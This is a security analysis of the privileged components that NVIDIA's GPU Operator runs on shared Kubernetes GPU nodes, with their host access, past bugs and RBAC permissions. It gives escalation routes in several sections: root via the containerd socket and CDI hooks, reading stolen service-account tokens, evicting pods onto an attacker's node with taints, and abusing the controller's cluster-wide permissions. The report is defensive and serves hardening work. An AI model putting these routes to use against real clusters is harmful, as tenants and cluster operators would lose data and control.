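# Privileged GPU Operator, driver and monitoring components on shared Kubernetes nodes: host access, vulnerabilities and leaked metrics

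## What runs on a shared GPU node

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and the nodes in this report are servers with NVIDIA GPUs. Sharing a cluster saves money and administrative work, so one GPU server often runs jobs side by side for several tenants, which may be customers, teams or users. The server also runs helper programs that load the GPU driver, prepare containers to use the GPU, check that the setup worked and publish measurements. Administrators usually install these programs with NVIDIA's GPU Operator. Several of these programs have root-level access to the machine, and every tenant on it depends on them.

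### Containers and the kernel they share

Tenants' jobs and helpers both run in containers. LearnKube's *From Linux Primitives to Kubernetes Security Contexts* describes a container as "just a regular Linux process". It runs directly on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux namespaces give the process its own view of the network, file mounts and process list, and cgroups cap the resources it can use. Because containers share the host's kernel while a virtual machine boots its own, Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, the project's guide to sharing clusters, ranks containers as the weaker boundary. If one tenant finds an exploitable bug in the shared kernel, everyone else on the node could be affected.

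A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes places together on a node. Its owner describes it in a text file called a manifest, and a scheduler picks the node. An agent on that node, called the kubelet, then tells the container runtime (containerd, for example) to start the containers. A DaemonSet is an object that keeps one copy of a pod on every matching node. Kubernetes matches nodes by short tags called labels. According to Kubernetes' *DaemonSet*, copies appear automatically when nodes join the cluster or when someone changes a node's labels.

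Kubernetes namespaces are unrelated to Linux namespaces. A Kubernetes namespace groups objects in the cluster's database, a bit like a folder, and administrators attach access rules to it. It does not divide the machines, so pods from two tenants' namespaces can run on the same node. By default, any pod can also open a network connection to any other.

A manifest can also take down parts of the fence around a container. These settings come up again and again with GPU helpers:

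- `hostPID: true` puts the pod into the node's own process list, so its containers can see every process on the machine, other tenants' included.
- `hostIPC: true` does the same for shared memory and the other channels that processes use to exchange data.
- `hostNetwork: true` gives the pod the node's network interfaces and address in place of private ones.
- A host path mount makes a directory or socket of the host visible inside the container. The security company Elastic publishes a detection rule for the sensitive ones, *Kubernetes Pod created with a Sensitive hostPath Volume*, because an intruder in such a container may be able to read other containers' data or pick up the access tokens of more powerful pods.
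- `privileged: true` grants all Linux capabilities, the pieces into which the kernel divides root's powers, whether or not the program needs them. As Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* sets out, it also overrides the limits that seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux would impose, three kernel mechanisms that restrict what a process may call or touch.

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* define three policy levels, and the middle one, Baseline, forbids everything on that list. The Privileged level has no restrictions and is meant for infrastructure that trusted users manage. In its installation guide, NVIDIA tells administrators of clusters that enforce these levels to label the operator's namespace `privileged`. Anyone who can create pods in that namespace can therefore request any host access without this check rejecting the pods.

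### Why a GPU needs software on the host

Containers use the host's kernel, so a container image can carry nearly everything a program needs except a kernel module. The kernel needs NVIDIA's driver modules before any process can use the GPU. Programs reach the driver through libraries outside the kernel, in user space. *GPU Operators*, in the documentation for the Kubernetes distribution RKE2, requires both the modules and the libraries on the host, and identifies `libnvidia-ml` as the library Kubernetes components use to communicate with the driver.

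The library and module versions must match. pando85's *NVIDIA Driver/Library Version Mismatch*, one administrator's notes, describes a mismatch on a host whose driver the GPU Operator was already managing. The operating system's automatic updates had changed the host's NVIDIA packages. A GPU helper pod then crashed and restarted hundreds of times, and the cluster could not schedule GPU work until someone resolved the mismatch.

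A new container can't use the GPU even if the node has a correct driver. Linux exposes the card as a set of device files, and a new container has neither those files nor the matching libraries. Something has to add both when the runtime creates the container.

NVIDIA describes configuring all this by hand as "difficult and prone to errors" and offers the GPU Operator as an alternative. In Kubernetes, an operator is a controller program that manages other software. It reads a description of the desired state and keeps creating or repairing objects until the cluster matches it. For the GPU Operator, that description is an object called the ClusterPolicy. NVIDIA recommends the operator especially for clusters that have to add GPU nodes quickly. With it, administrators can keep one standard operating system image for CPU and GPU machines, and can swap a component by stopping one container and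 starting another.

Administrators used to load kernel modules and restart system services as root, then log out. The drawback of the operator's convenience is that containers now do this work and keep running afterwards. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* cites these tasks as the reason several components run privileged.

On some clusters, the operator doesn't install all of the GPU software. An administrator can include the driver in the operating system image and turn off driver installation in the operator, and NVIDIA's DGX servers can come with the driver and runtime support already installed. Google Cloud's *Manage the GPU Stack with the NVIDIA GPU Operator* gives a procedure for Google's managed Kubernetes service in which a separate DaemonSet installs the driver before the operator is installed.

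### From a new node to its first GPU job

Suppose a server with four GPUs joins a cluster that already runs the operator. The operator deploys components that NVIDIA calls operands, described below in the order in which they become useful.

Node Feature Discovery, a general Kubernetes add-on that the operator installs by default, runs a worker on each node to detect its hardware. If the worker finds a device with NVIDIA's vendor number, 10de, the node gets the label `feature.node.kubernetes.io/pci-10de.present=true`. The operator treats a node with this label as a GPU node. The operands' DaemonSets then place their pods on it without anyone's approval, though an administrator can exempt a node with another label.

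The driver pod starts with the driver manager, an init container, which must finish before the pod's main container can start. It makes sure that nothing is still using an old driver and unloads any old modules. If the node already has a driver, the init container labels the node so that the driver pod is removed, while the other operands keep running.

Otherwise, the driver container loads the driver. A Red Hat article on version 1.9 of the operator, an old release, describes how this worked. A kernel module works only with the exact kernel it was built for, so the image contained a generic installer and scripts that built the driver on the node for that node's kernel and loaded it into kernel memory. The container then started a few supporting services and slept. The operator can now use prebuilt modules instead, but this option is off by default in version 26.3.3. With either method, the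 privileged container stays on the node after the driver is loaded.

A driver upgrade repeats the sequence on a node that tenants are already using. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* describes a controller that closes the node to new work, deletes the pods that hold GPUs, restarts the driver pod with the new version, validates it and reopens the node. By default, the controller upgrades one node at a time.

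Next, the Container Toolkit configures the container runtime to use GPUs. Its pod installs NVIDIA's runtime program on the host. According to NVIDIA's instructions for an earlier release, it then edits containerd's configuration file, by default `/etc/containerd/config.toml`, and signals containerd to reload it. On RKE2, that signal restarts the whole Kubernetes distribution on the node. Since version 25.10, the operator has by default used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard description of the devices and files that a runtime should add to a container. A newer plugin mechanism would remove the need for the toolkit to edit the configuration, but as of version 26.3.3 NVIDIA did not recommend it for production.

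The validator controls the order in which the other components start. According to NVIDIA, it runs a series of checks, with one init container for each component, and records each result as a status file under `/run/nvidia/validations`. The other operands check these files to see whether their dependencies are ready, so the start-up order comes mostly from operands waiting for one another. In the example listing in NVIDIA's installation guide, the driver, toolkit and device plugin pods are all about six and a half minutes old, while the pod that runs a small test computation is nearly two minutes younger. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* report that, until version 26.7.1, operands could start after a driver pod restarted but before the driver's libraries were back, and some of them failed.

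Once the driver and runtime are in place, the device plugin registers the GPUs with Kubernetes as a countable resource named `nvidia.com/gpu`, and the node's entry now shows four. The scheduler can't assign GPUs on this node until that count appears. A companion component, GPU Feature Discovery, adds labels with details such as the driver version.

Monitoring starts at about the same point. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is NVIDIA's software for reading a GPU's condition, and DCGM Exporter publishes the readings over HTTP, where the metrics system Prometheus usually collects them. The GPU Operator enables the exporter by default. DCGM sometimes runs in its own pod, as the listing in Red Hat's *Installing the NVIDIA GPU Operator* shows, but the default listing in NVIDIA's current guide includes only the exporter.

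MIG Manager runs only on nodes whose GPUs, such as the A100, support Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's hardware partitioning of one GPU into several. An administrator requests a partitioning by setting a label on the node, and MIG Manager detects the change and reconfigures the GPU.

A tenant can now run a GPU job, such as NVIDIA's sample, which adds two vectors of 50,000 elements. Only one line of its manifest concerns the GPU, `nvidia.com/gpu: 1`. The scheduler finds a node with a free GPU, the runtime adds the device files and libraries to the new container, and the program calls the driver in the host kernel. The job copies its data to the card and back and prints "Test PASSED". The tenant neither requested nor received any privileges, but privileged operands prepared each component the job used. In a default installation without MIG, seven operator pods are still running on the node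 when the job exits.

Clusters that give GPUs to virtual machines run different components. Where a virtual machine gets a whole card, NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with KubeVirt* lists only two components for the node: the VFIO Manager, which binds every GPU to a pass-through driver called `vfio-pci`, and a device plugin that advertises the GPUs. The host has no NVIDIA driver container and no DCGM. Where several virtual machines take turns on one card, the host runs an NVIDIA driver called the vGPU Manager, and NVIDIA describes another component that creates the virtual devices. Version 26.7.0 introduced a second way to install the container stack, in which a GPUCluster object replaces the ClusterPolicy and a driver for Kubernetes' newer resource-claim system allocates the GPUs. RKE2 still labels this method experimental.

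AMD's stack is similar to NVIDIA's. AMD's *Operator Overview* lists a controller that coordinates driver installation, Node Feature Discovery, a device plugin, a node labeller and a metrics exporter. Concerns about host access therefore apply to both vendors, although each has its own specific flaws and default settings.

### Four attacker positions

An attacker may want root on a shared GPU node's host, other tenants' data and model weights, or only to know what other tenants are running and when. Root on the host usually gives access to the other two, since root can inspect any process and read any mounted file. Learning about other tenants' activity is easier and sometimes possible without breaking into anything. How hard each goal is depends on where the attacker starts.

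A tenant with an ordinary GPU pod can run any code inside a container on the node and usually chooses the container image. The Container Toolkit modifies that container as the runtime creates it, and the kernel driver handles every request the tenant's code makes to the GPU. Both run with full privileges on the host, so a flaw in either could give the tenant root access. A malicious tenant would first try to control the host, then use it to reach other tenants' data and model weights.

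For an attacker who can reach a network port but has no code on the node and no credentials, the obvious target is DCGM Exporter. Other pods in the cluster can connect to it unless the administrator has set network rules to block them. One configuration option also exposes its port on the node's own address, which people outside the cluster may be able to reach. The attacker would mostly learn which GPUs are busy, when, and how heavily.

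A more advanced attacker already controls one agent, such as the exporter, or a whole node. An attacker who controls an agent will next try to get root on the host, unless the agent effectively has it already, while one who controls a node will try to reach the rest of the cluster. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a skilled attacker could use the permissions of the kubelet, or of other pods on the node, to reach tenants' workloads on other nodes. Giving each tenant separate nodes does not fully prevent this, because DaemonSets run the same agents on all of them.

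Finally, an attacker may be able to change the operator's configuration or images, which requires no software flaw. A single command can point the ClusterPolicy at a different driver image. The upgrade controller will then roll that image out to each node, where it loads code into the kernel as designed. A stolen administrator credential or control of the image registry would be enough. The attacker's goal is lasting root access on every GPU node. NVIDIA advises that only the cluster administrator should have access to the operator's namespace, but the ClusterPolicy belongs to no namespace, so administrators have to guard it separately.

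## Documented host access of each component

NVIDIA states that several operands, "such as the driver containers and container toolkit", require `privileged: true`, `hostPID: true` and `hostIPC: true`. It says they need these settings to use the host's file system and hardware devices, restart system services such as containerd, and load and unload kernel modules.

The reasons NVIDIA lists account fairly well for `privileged` and `hostPID`, but none obviously calls for `hostIPC`. Loading a kernel module requires a capability that ordinary containers lack and `privileged` supplies. To signal containerd to reload, a program must be able to see it in its process list, which requires `hostPID`. In *Kubernetes CUDA IPC*, harche (2025) switched these settings on and off while GPU programs in separate pods tried to share GPU memory. The programs needed `hostPID`, but they could do without `hostIPC`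 if they exchanged their memory handles through files. These were ordinary workloads, so the test doesn't prove that operands could drop `hostIPC` too, but `hostIPC` still has the weakest justification of the settings.

An attacker who controls an operand container with both `hostPID` and `privileged` set can open a root shell on the node without exploiting any flaw. `hostPID` makes the host's first process visible, and `privileged` lets the attacker join that process's namespaces. Removing the operand's other mounts or capabilities would barely limit the worst-case damage.

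Other operands have different access. The table combines NVIDIA's documentation with published manifests and descriptions of running pods. Host paths change between releases, so most rows include the version they describe. A dash means that these sources don't specify the setting.

| Component | Privileged | Host namespaces | Host paths and sockets | Added capabilities | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
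| Driver container (26.7.0) | Yes | PID, IPC | `/run/nvidia/driver`, `/sys/devices/system`; also `/lib/modules` for prebuilt modules on SUSE | All | Build, load and unload kernel modules |
| Driver manager (26.3.1) | — | Those of its pod | Whole host file system, at `/host` | — | Find an existing driver, unload old modules |
| Container Toolkit (25.10.0) | Yes | PID, IPC | `/` read-only; `/etc/containerd`, `/run/containerd` and its socket, `/usr/local/nvidia`, `/var/run/cdi` and `/run/containers/oci/hooks.d` writable | All | Install the runtime program, configure and restart containerd |
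| Validator, driver check (25.10.0) | — | Those of its pod | `/` read-only; `/dev/char`, `/run/nvidia/driver` and `/run/nvidia/validations` writable | — | Test the driver, create device links, write status files |
| Device plugin | Varies by manifest | — | `/var/lib/kubelet/device-plugins`, `/var/run/cdi` | `SYS_ADMIN` in some manifests | Register GPUs and assign them to containers |
| MIG Manager (26.3.0) | — | IPC | Host root, used through `chroot`; `/usr/local/nvidia/mig-manager` | — | Repartition GPUs, restart host services |
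| DCGM Exporter (standalone) | No | None by default | `/var/lib/kubelet/pod-resources`, read-only | `SYS_ADMIN` | Read GPU metrics and match them to pods |
| vGPU Manager | Yes | PID | `/sys/bus/pci/devices` | All | Load the host driver, divide GPUs between virtual machines |

### The driver container and driver manager

The driver container loads code into the kernel, so it probably needs root-level access while it works. An attacker who controls the container can load a malicious kernel module. Because the kernel runs beneath every container on the node, the module can read any tenant's memory and hide itself from monitoring tools. A host that accepts only signed modules would reject an unsigned one, but the attacker would still have a root shell.

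Editing one manifest field can change what this container runs. StarlingX, an open-source cloud platform, needed extra kernel headers for the driver build, so its patch to an old driver manifest replaces the start command with a short shell script that copies the headers into place and then starts the installer. The patch keeps `privileged: true`. An attacker who can edit the start command gets the same result as one who swaps the driver image.

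The driver pod can also run other software besides the driver, with root-level access for as long as the node is up. If an administrator enables the older kind of RDMA support, which lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly, the pod gains a container for the `nvidia-peermem` module. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* also describes an init container that waits for the network card's drivers. On systems with the newer NVLink connections between GPUs, such as the HGX B200, the driver container also starts Fabric Manager and the NVLink Subnet Manager.

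Some of this access may be avoidable after installation. Since version 26.3.0, a restarted driver container reuses the modules already on the node if its configuration hasn't changed, so recovery takes seconds instead of minutes. The modules evidently outlive the container that loaded them, so in principle a short-lived installer could load them and exit, and the supporting services could run with less access. Administrators who preinstall the driver on the host don't need the driver container. However, because modules persist, deleting a compromised driver pod does not remove what it put into the kernel.

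A bug fix can widen a host mount. Until version 26.7.0, the driver pod mounted a single file under `/sys/devices/system` and failed to start on kernels that lack the file. NVIDIA fixed this by mounting the file's parent directory. The change makes no practical difference in a privileged container, but a similar fix in a more restricted operand would deserve closer review.

*GPU Passthrough Fails on a Host with a Pre-installed NVIDIA Driver*, from the Kubernetes-based cloud platform Cozystack, describes how the driver manager in version 26.3.1 of the operator checks whether the host already has a driver. The container mounts the host's file system at `/host` and runs `chroot /host nvidia-smi` with options that print the driver version. The `chroot` command makes `/host` the root directory of the new process, so the container runs the host's copy of `nvidia-smi` with the host's libraries. The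 driver manager treats any output as proof that a driver is installed. Cozystack found no setting that turns this check off, and `FORCE_REINSTALL` only affects a later step.

The mount that makes `chroot` possible could let an attacker in the driver manager read every tenant's files on the node's disk, along with the kubelet's credentials. Running `chroot` isn't an escape in itself, because the process keeps the container's namespaces and capabilities. The check that uses `chroot` looks replaceable, since the kernel publishes a loaded NVIDIA driver's version in a file under `/sys`, which a program can read without running anything from the host. That file would miss a driver that is installed but not loaded, and the driver manager would still need its privileges to unload old modules.

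On nodes that divide GPUs between virtual machines, the vGPU Manager replaces the driver container. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* describes its pod as privileged, with `hostPID`. On recent cards such as the L40S, an administrator sets the size of a virtual GPU by opening a shell in that pod and writing a profile number to a file under `/sys/bus/pci/devices`. The setting is lost at every reboot. Cozystack suggests restoring it with a small DaemonSet, which would add another component with write access to the host.

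### The Container Toolkit

A bug report from November 2025 contains an unusually complete list of the toolkit pod's mounts. The GitHub user yiminghub2024, in *gpu-operator pod for vgpu is Init:CrashLoopBackOff (failed to load module nvidia-uvm)*, posted the description of a pod from version 25.10.0 on a server with seven V100 GPUs. The pod mounts the host's root directory read-only, which sounds reassuring, but it can write to several places from which containerd takes instructions or programs:

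- `/run/containerd` holds containerd's socket. A root process that can connect to it can have containerd start a new container with any mounts and privileges. Kubernetes' admission policies don't apply, because the request never passes through the Kubernetes API.
- `/etc/containerd` holds the configuration that determines which program creates containers.
- `/usr/local/nvidia` is where the toolkit installs NVIDIA's runtime program, which containerd can start as root.
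- `/var/run/cdi` holds CDI files. Besides devices, these can specify hooks, programs that the runtime executes on the host while it creates a container.

An attacker could become root on the host through any of these directories. Removing `privileged` from the toolkit would therefore not contain an attacker who controls it unless the mounts were also removed. The attacker could, for example, add a hook and wait for the next GPU job to start, or replace the runtime program with a version that copies each tenant's files as its container starts.

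One of the pod's mounts on that server looks unnecessary. It gives the pod write access to `/run/containers/oci/hooks.d`, a hook directory for the CRI-O container runtime, but the pod is configured to use containerd instead.

The Node Resource Interface (NRI), a newer plugin mechanism, lets a plugin change containers as the runtime creates them, so the toolkit doesn't have to edit containerd's configuration. Since version 26.7.0, the operator also omits the configuration mounts when NRI is enabled. A new default restriction allows only pods in the operator's own namespace to request the special devices meant for management containers, which get access to every GPU on a node without Kubernetes allocating them. But an attacker who controls an NRI plugin can still add a host directory to a tenant's container, so the toolkit remains as sensitive as before.

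Without NRI, a management container gets its GPUs when its pod selects the `nvidia` runtime class and sets the environment variable `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, which bypasses Kubernetes' allocation. NVIDIA recommends that only management containers use the variable. Tenants on shared nodes usually write their own manifests, so an administrator would need a separate rule to enforce this.

The toolkit can also prevent tighter confinement of tenants. Kubernetes can give a pod its own user namespace, in which root inside the container is an unprivileged user on the host. NVIDIA's notes for version 26.3.1 list this as unsupported for pods that request GPUs and for the operator's own pods. One of the toolkit's hooks runs as the unprivileged user and can't read the container's configuration, so the container fails to start. Version 26.7.1 includes a fix under the same issue number, but NVIDIA describes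 it only for Podman, a different container tool, with version 1.27 or later of the low-level runtime crun.

### The validator

In yiminghub2024's pod, the validator tried to change the host as well as inspect it. Its driver check ran as an init container with the host's root directory mounted read-only. It found the host's driver and ran `nvidia-smi`, which listed all seven GPUs. It then tried to load the kernel module `nvidia-uvm` so that it could create links to NVIDIA's device files under `/dev/char`.

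That second step failed because the host's virtual-GPU driver came without the module. After 57 minutes, the check had restarted 16 times. The device plugin, DCGM Exporter and GPU Feature Discovery were still waiting to start, so the node couldn't offer any of its seven visible GPUs to Kubernetes.

Loading a module requires more than read access to files, so this check needs privileges close to those of the driver container, at least on hosts where the module isn't loaded yet. An attacker with those privileges could take over the host in the same way. An attacker who could only write to `/run/nvidia/validations` could do much less, but by deleting or forging status files there, they could keep operands from starting or make them start too early, which could take the node's GPUs out of service.

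The links in `/dev/char` work around a bug in runtimes that let systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux hosts, manage cgroups. Administrators can turn the links off with the setting `DISABLE_DEV_CHAR_SYMLINK_CREATION`. Where the bug doesn't apply, both the write access to `/dev/char` and the validator's attempt to load modules look avoidable.

Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's registry of hardened container images, rebuilt several of these components to run as an ordinary user called `nvidia` instead of root. *nvidia gpu operator components require root permissions*, a bug report on version 24.3.0, describes the resulting permission errors in nine containers. The reporter got everything working by setting the init containers' user back to root, and believes the validator's checks need to read, write and execute files anywhere on the host.

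The last claim seems too strong, since the driver check in version 25.10.0 mounts the host's root directory read-only and has separate write access to three narrower paths. The Iron Bank failure shows that the images didn't work when run as an ordinary user, but the reporter didn't test whether root with a short list of capabilities would have been enough.

### The device plugin and the network devices it handed out

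NVIDIA's GPU device plugin can sometimes run with just one added capability, `SYS_ADMIN`, and access to the kubelet's device-plugin directory, the CDI directory and a couple of paths for sharing GPUs between processes. Security guidance, however, often treats all GPU device plugins as privileged. *GPU Device Plugins*, from the security company SentinelOne, says they typically need privileged access, and shows a pod that runs as root with `/`, `/dev`, `/proc` and `/etc/nvidia` mounted. An attacker who compromised a plugin deployed with that manifest would effectively control the host.

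Even with the smaller set, the plugin controls which host resources are added to tenants' containers. After the scheduler places a GPU job on a node, the kubelet calls the plugin, which returns a list of device files, host directories and environment variables to add to the job's container. An attacker who controls the plugin could add the host's root directory to that list, start their own GPU job and read the host's whole disk from inside it. This access comes from the plugin's role in Kubernetes, so reducing its capabilities would not remove it.

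A configuration mistake can also change which host devices tenants can access. In version 26.3.3, NVIDIA fixed a regression in which the device plugin had two feature flags on by default, `MOFED_ENABLED` for Mellanox network drivers and `GDS_ENABLED` for direct transfers between GPUs and storage. With the flags on, the plugin put all of the node's ibverbs devices, which programs use to operate RDMA network cards directly, into the containers of GPU workloads. A tenant whose manifest asked for one GPU and no special networking could get access to every RDMA card on the server.

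NVIDIA describes the result as disruption to jobs that used RDMA or NCCL, its library for moving data between GPUs, because they encountered network interfaces that weren't intended for them. It lists the fix among ordinary bug fixes, without a CVE number. On a shared node this was also an isolation problem, because RDMA traffic goes from the program to the network card without passing through the host kernel's network stack, where Kubernetes' network rules usually take effect. Whether a tenant could have reached other tenants' machines this way would have depended on how the administrator had partitioned the network, and NVIDIA reports no case of it.

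The operator now sets each node's flags according to the kernel modules loaded on it, so nodes in one cluster can still differ in what they expose to tenants. The plugin's privileges did not contribute to the regression, so an administrator who reviewed only its security settings would have missed it. Listing the device files inside a running GPU container would have shown it immediately.

### MIG Manager

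The driver manager runs a program that is already on the host, but MIG Manager, according to NVIDIA, copies its own program, `nvidia-mig-parted`, to the host and runs it there through `chroot`. NVIDIA described the copying when it explained a bug in version 26.3.0. It had built the program for a newer system than Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, so on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 hosts with a preinstalled driver, the copy couldn't find the C library versions it needed. NVIDIA's workaround was to go back to an older MIG Manager.

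Comments in the operator's configuration file, reproduced in the Iron Bank report, give one reason for this design. MIG Manager and the toolkit may have to stop, start or restart systemd services on the host, so they must be able to `chroot` into the mounted file system. According to NVIDIA, MIG Manager also has to shut down all attached GPU clients before it repartitions the GPU, and it brings them back afterwards. On cloud servers it may also have to reboot the node, for which NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with MIG* gives the `WITH_REBOOT` setting.

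An attacker in this container can use the same mechanism to put any program on the host and run it. They could also interrupt every tenant's GPU jobs, which might look like routine maintenance. A node label triggers the interruption, so someone who can change node labels through the Kubernetes API could cause it without access to the container.

PodSecurityPolicies, which Kubernetes used before its current security standards, blocked the MIG Manager pod because it uses `hostIPC`. Mac Chaffee's *Fix PodSecurityPolicies not allowing mig-manager* proposed loosening the policy to fit the pod's manifest. The proposal doesn't explain what MIG Manager uses the host's IPC namespace for.

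Administrators who rarely repartition their GPUs don't need MIG Manager running all the time and can stop it on a node with the label `nvidia.com/gpu.deploy.mig-manager=false`. However, GPU partitions don't survive a reboot, so MIG Manager would have to run again after each one.

### DCGM Exporter

DCGM Exporter has much less host access than the driver container or toolkit, though how much depends on which metrics an administrator wants. An older manifest in NVIDIA's *dcgm exporter* repository, for version 3.4.1, runs it as root, adds no capabilities, and mounts one host directory, `/var/lib/kubelet/pod-resources`, read-only. The exporter uses the socket in that directory to see which pod holds which GPU. The kubelet accepts only queries on this socket, so an attacker could use it to learn the names and namespaces of pods on the node but couldn't reassign their devices.

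Profiling metrics, which show how heavily a job uses particular parts of the GPU, require more access. Chainguard, a supplier of hardened container images, adds `SYS_ADMIN` in its chart for the exporter and notes that these metrics require it. The chart drops every other capability and prevents the process from gaining new privileges. That is a sensible reduction, but `SYS_ADMIN` is the broadest Linux capability and covers mounting file systems and joining other namespaces, among much else. Attackers have known ways to get from a container with `SYS_ADMIN` to root on older or loosely configured hosts. Strict AppArmor or SELinux rules may confine them to the container.

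Administrators who don't need profiling metrics can therefore remove the exporter's most dangerous privilege. Some monitoring setups instead give the exporter more access to the host. Splunk's *Configure the DCGM Exporter (Kubernetes)*, for example, provides a manifest that sets `hostPID: true` and adds `SYS_ADMIN`. With both settings, an attacker in the otherwise fairly contained exporter can see the host's processes and may be able to join their namespaces, which is nearly the access an attacker would have inside the driver container.

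NVIDIA has removed some access that the exporter didn't need. On OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes distribution, an init container used to change the SELinux labels of the kubelet's pod-resources directory and socket on the host so that the exporter could use them. Christopher Desiniotis of NVIDIA deleted the init container in February 2026. According to the commit message, available on the code-coverage site Coveralls (2026), changing such labels on host files is not recommended. When Desiniotis restored the default labels on OpenShift 4.14 and 4.20, the exporter could still query the kubelet, so the init container had weakened a host protection unnecessarily on those versions.

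### From manifests to actual risk

A cluster's settings can differ from the defaults, so an administrator who wants to know what the operands can do on a node has to inspect the pods running there. Since version 26.3.1, administrators can set `hostNetwork: true` for any operand; previously, they could do this only for DCGM Exporter. This setting lets a pod reach services on the node that listen only for local connections. Settings also differ by platform. In version 26.7.2, NVIDIA fixed GPU sharing on OpenShift under the operator's new resource-claim method by letting pods that run under the GPU allocation driver's service account use `hostPID`.

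Manifests are good evidence of how much damage an attacker could do from inside a container, but not of how the attacker would get in. The toolkit container in yiminghub2024's report has root-level access and no declared network port. DCGM Exporter has less access but serves metrics on port 9400. To take over the toolkit pod, a tenant would need something more, such as a malicious image or permission to run commands in the operator's namespace.

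The toolkit pod installs the toolkit's most exposed code, the runtime program and its hooks, on the host. These programs run as root each time a tenant's GPU container starts, and they process settings and files that the tenant supplied. The DaemonSet's security settings don't apply to them, so removing every privilege from the toolkit pod after installation wouldn't make a flaw in these programs any less dangerous.

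## Permissions in the Kubernetes API

An attacker with root on one GPU node can also gain power over the rest of the cluster, because most pods hold a credential for the Kubernetes API, which administrators and programs use to read and change everything in the cluster. A pod uses the API under an identity called a service account. Unless the manifest opts out, the kubelet places a token for that account in the pod's file system, and anyone who copies the token can act as the account.

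Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what each account may do. A Role lists allowed actions in one namespace, a ClusterRole can allow them across the whole cluster, and a binding gives either one to an account. Each action combines a verb, such as `get`, `update` or `delete`, with a kind of object, such as pods, nodes or Secrets (which hold passwords and keys).

Root on a node can read the tokens of all pods running there. SentinelOne's *Climbing The Ladder* describes a scenario in which the attacker doesn't need root. The attacker controls a log-collecting pod that mounts `/var/lib/kubelet/pods`, where the kubelet stores the tokens. They copy other pods' tokens, use one that belongs to a networking DaemonSet to create a pod in the `kube-system` namespace, and become cluster administrator. Read access is enough to copy a token, so the toolkit's read-only mount of the host's root directory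 also exposes the tokens.

A DaemonSet runs its pods under the same account on every matching node. An attacker who gets root on any of these nodes therefore gets all of that account's permissions, including those that apply to other nodes.

### How common powerful DaemonSets are

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied this pattern in the components that Kubernetes platforms install for themselves. *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (Avrahami, 2022), a talk on the study, lists the eight products the team analysed in February 2022: four managed services or distributions (AKS, EKS, GKE and OpenShift) and four network plugins (Antrea, Calico, Cilium and Weave Net). Five of the eight installed a DaemonSet with powerful permissions by default. In four, an attacker who escaped from a single container could take over the cluster.

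Avrahami counted a permission as powerful if it let an attacker change access rules, obtain other accounts' tokens, run code in other pods or "steal" pods. Stealing a pod means forcing it to restart on a node the attacker controls, where the attacker can read its token. Unit 42 describes how to do this with nothing more than permission to update nodes:

1. The attacker puts a taint, a mark that keeps new pods away, on every node except their own.
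2. They put a stronger taint on the node where the target pod runs, which makes Kubernetes evict it.
3. Kubernetes recreates the pod on the only node still open to it, the attacker's.

Many DaemonSet pods only need to manage the node they run on, but RBAC can't restrict them to it, so an account allowed to update its own node can update every node.

The platforms have since fixed the escalation paths that Unit 42 reported, one of them through an optional add-on. Cilium removed its DaemonSet's permission to delete pods, which it did not need, and GKE moved some tasks from a DaemonSet to the control plane, the machines that run the cluster's central services. EKS and AKS kept the permission to update nodes but added a check on each request. On EKS, the check stops the `aws-node` account from tainting nodes. On AKS, it stops a `cloud-node-manager` pod from changing any node but its own. The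 AKS check became possible when Kubernetes started recording in each token which pod it belongs to.

These checks cover the platforms' own accounts. Unit 42 warned that third-party add-ons could bring the problem back, and the GPU Operator is such an add-on. The study didn't include it, so the 2022 percentages are weak evidence about GPU clusters today.

Later work has looked more closely at add-ons. Red Hat Developer's *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (2026) reports that many operators can create or change ClusterRoleBindings across the cluster, often because someone copied the rule from a broader template. In its example, an attacker uses such an operator's token to make the operator a cluster administrator with one command. That command would fail on a standard cluster, because Kubernetes doesn't let an account grant permissions it lacks unless it also has the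 verb `bind` for the role in question. In the attack scenario in *JANUS* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, the controller is allowed both to create ClusterRoleBindings and to `bind` the `cluster-admin` role. The `bind` verb makes a large difference for the GPU Operator.

### The central controller

The operator's controller runs in a single pod. The GitHub user hsinhoyeh (2023) published a full set of manifests for version 23.3.2 in October of that year. In them, the controller's container was not privileged and mounted one host file, `/etc/os-release`, read-only. However, its API account had every verb on pods, nodes, Secrets and DaemonSets in all namespaces, and on Roles, ClusterRoles, RoleBindings and ClusterRoleBindings. These verbs include `bind`, so anyone with the account's token could have made themselves cluster administrator.

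The same manifests gave the controller's ClusterRole to a second account, `node-feature-discovery`, which the Node Feature Discovery worker uses on every node it runs on. The worker ran as an ordinary user with no Linux capabilities and only read-only host mounts, so a review of host access would have rated it among the safest pods on the node. Yet an attacker who got root on any of those nodes, with or without a GPU, would have found a token that gave them control of the cluster. Unit 42 had found the same flaw in half of its sample the year before.

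According to RKE2, version 25.10 and all earlier versions, including 23.3.2, no longer get fixes. Administrators can list what the account may do in their own cluster with `kubectl auth can-i --list --as=system:serviceaccount:gpu-operator:node-feature-discovery`.

By November 2025, NVIDIA had narrowed the rule on cluster-wide roles so that it no longer included `bind`. The GitHub user lokielse quotes the rule in a proposed change to the operator's code, *Restrict ClusterRole and ClusterRoleBinding RBAC permissions to managed resources only*. The rule let the controller create, read, update and delete any ClusterRole or ClusterRoleBinding. Unless another rule supplies `bind`, an attacker who steals the controller's token can't simply assign themselves `cluster-admin`.

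A thief could still do serious damage with the token. The controller creates privileged DaemonSets, so its account can put a root-level container on any node. If administrators run their own control plane, that may include the machines that hold the cluster's database and signing keys. The rule against granting extra permissions also doesn't stop the thief from deleting other people's bindings, which could lock out administrators or break other software. And because the controller creates the operands' roles, without `bind` it has to hold every permission it gives them.

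lokielse proposed limiting updates and deletions to 14 named roles that the operator manages. Creation would remain unrestricted, since RBAC can't limit it by name. The proposal was still open in February 2026. It would now need at least one more name, because NVIDIA later added a role for DCGM Exporter.

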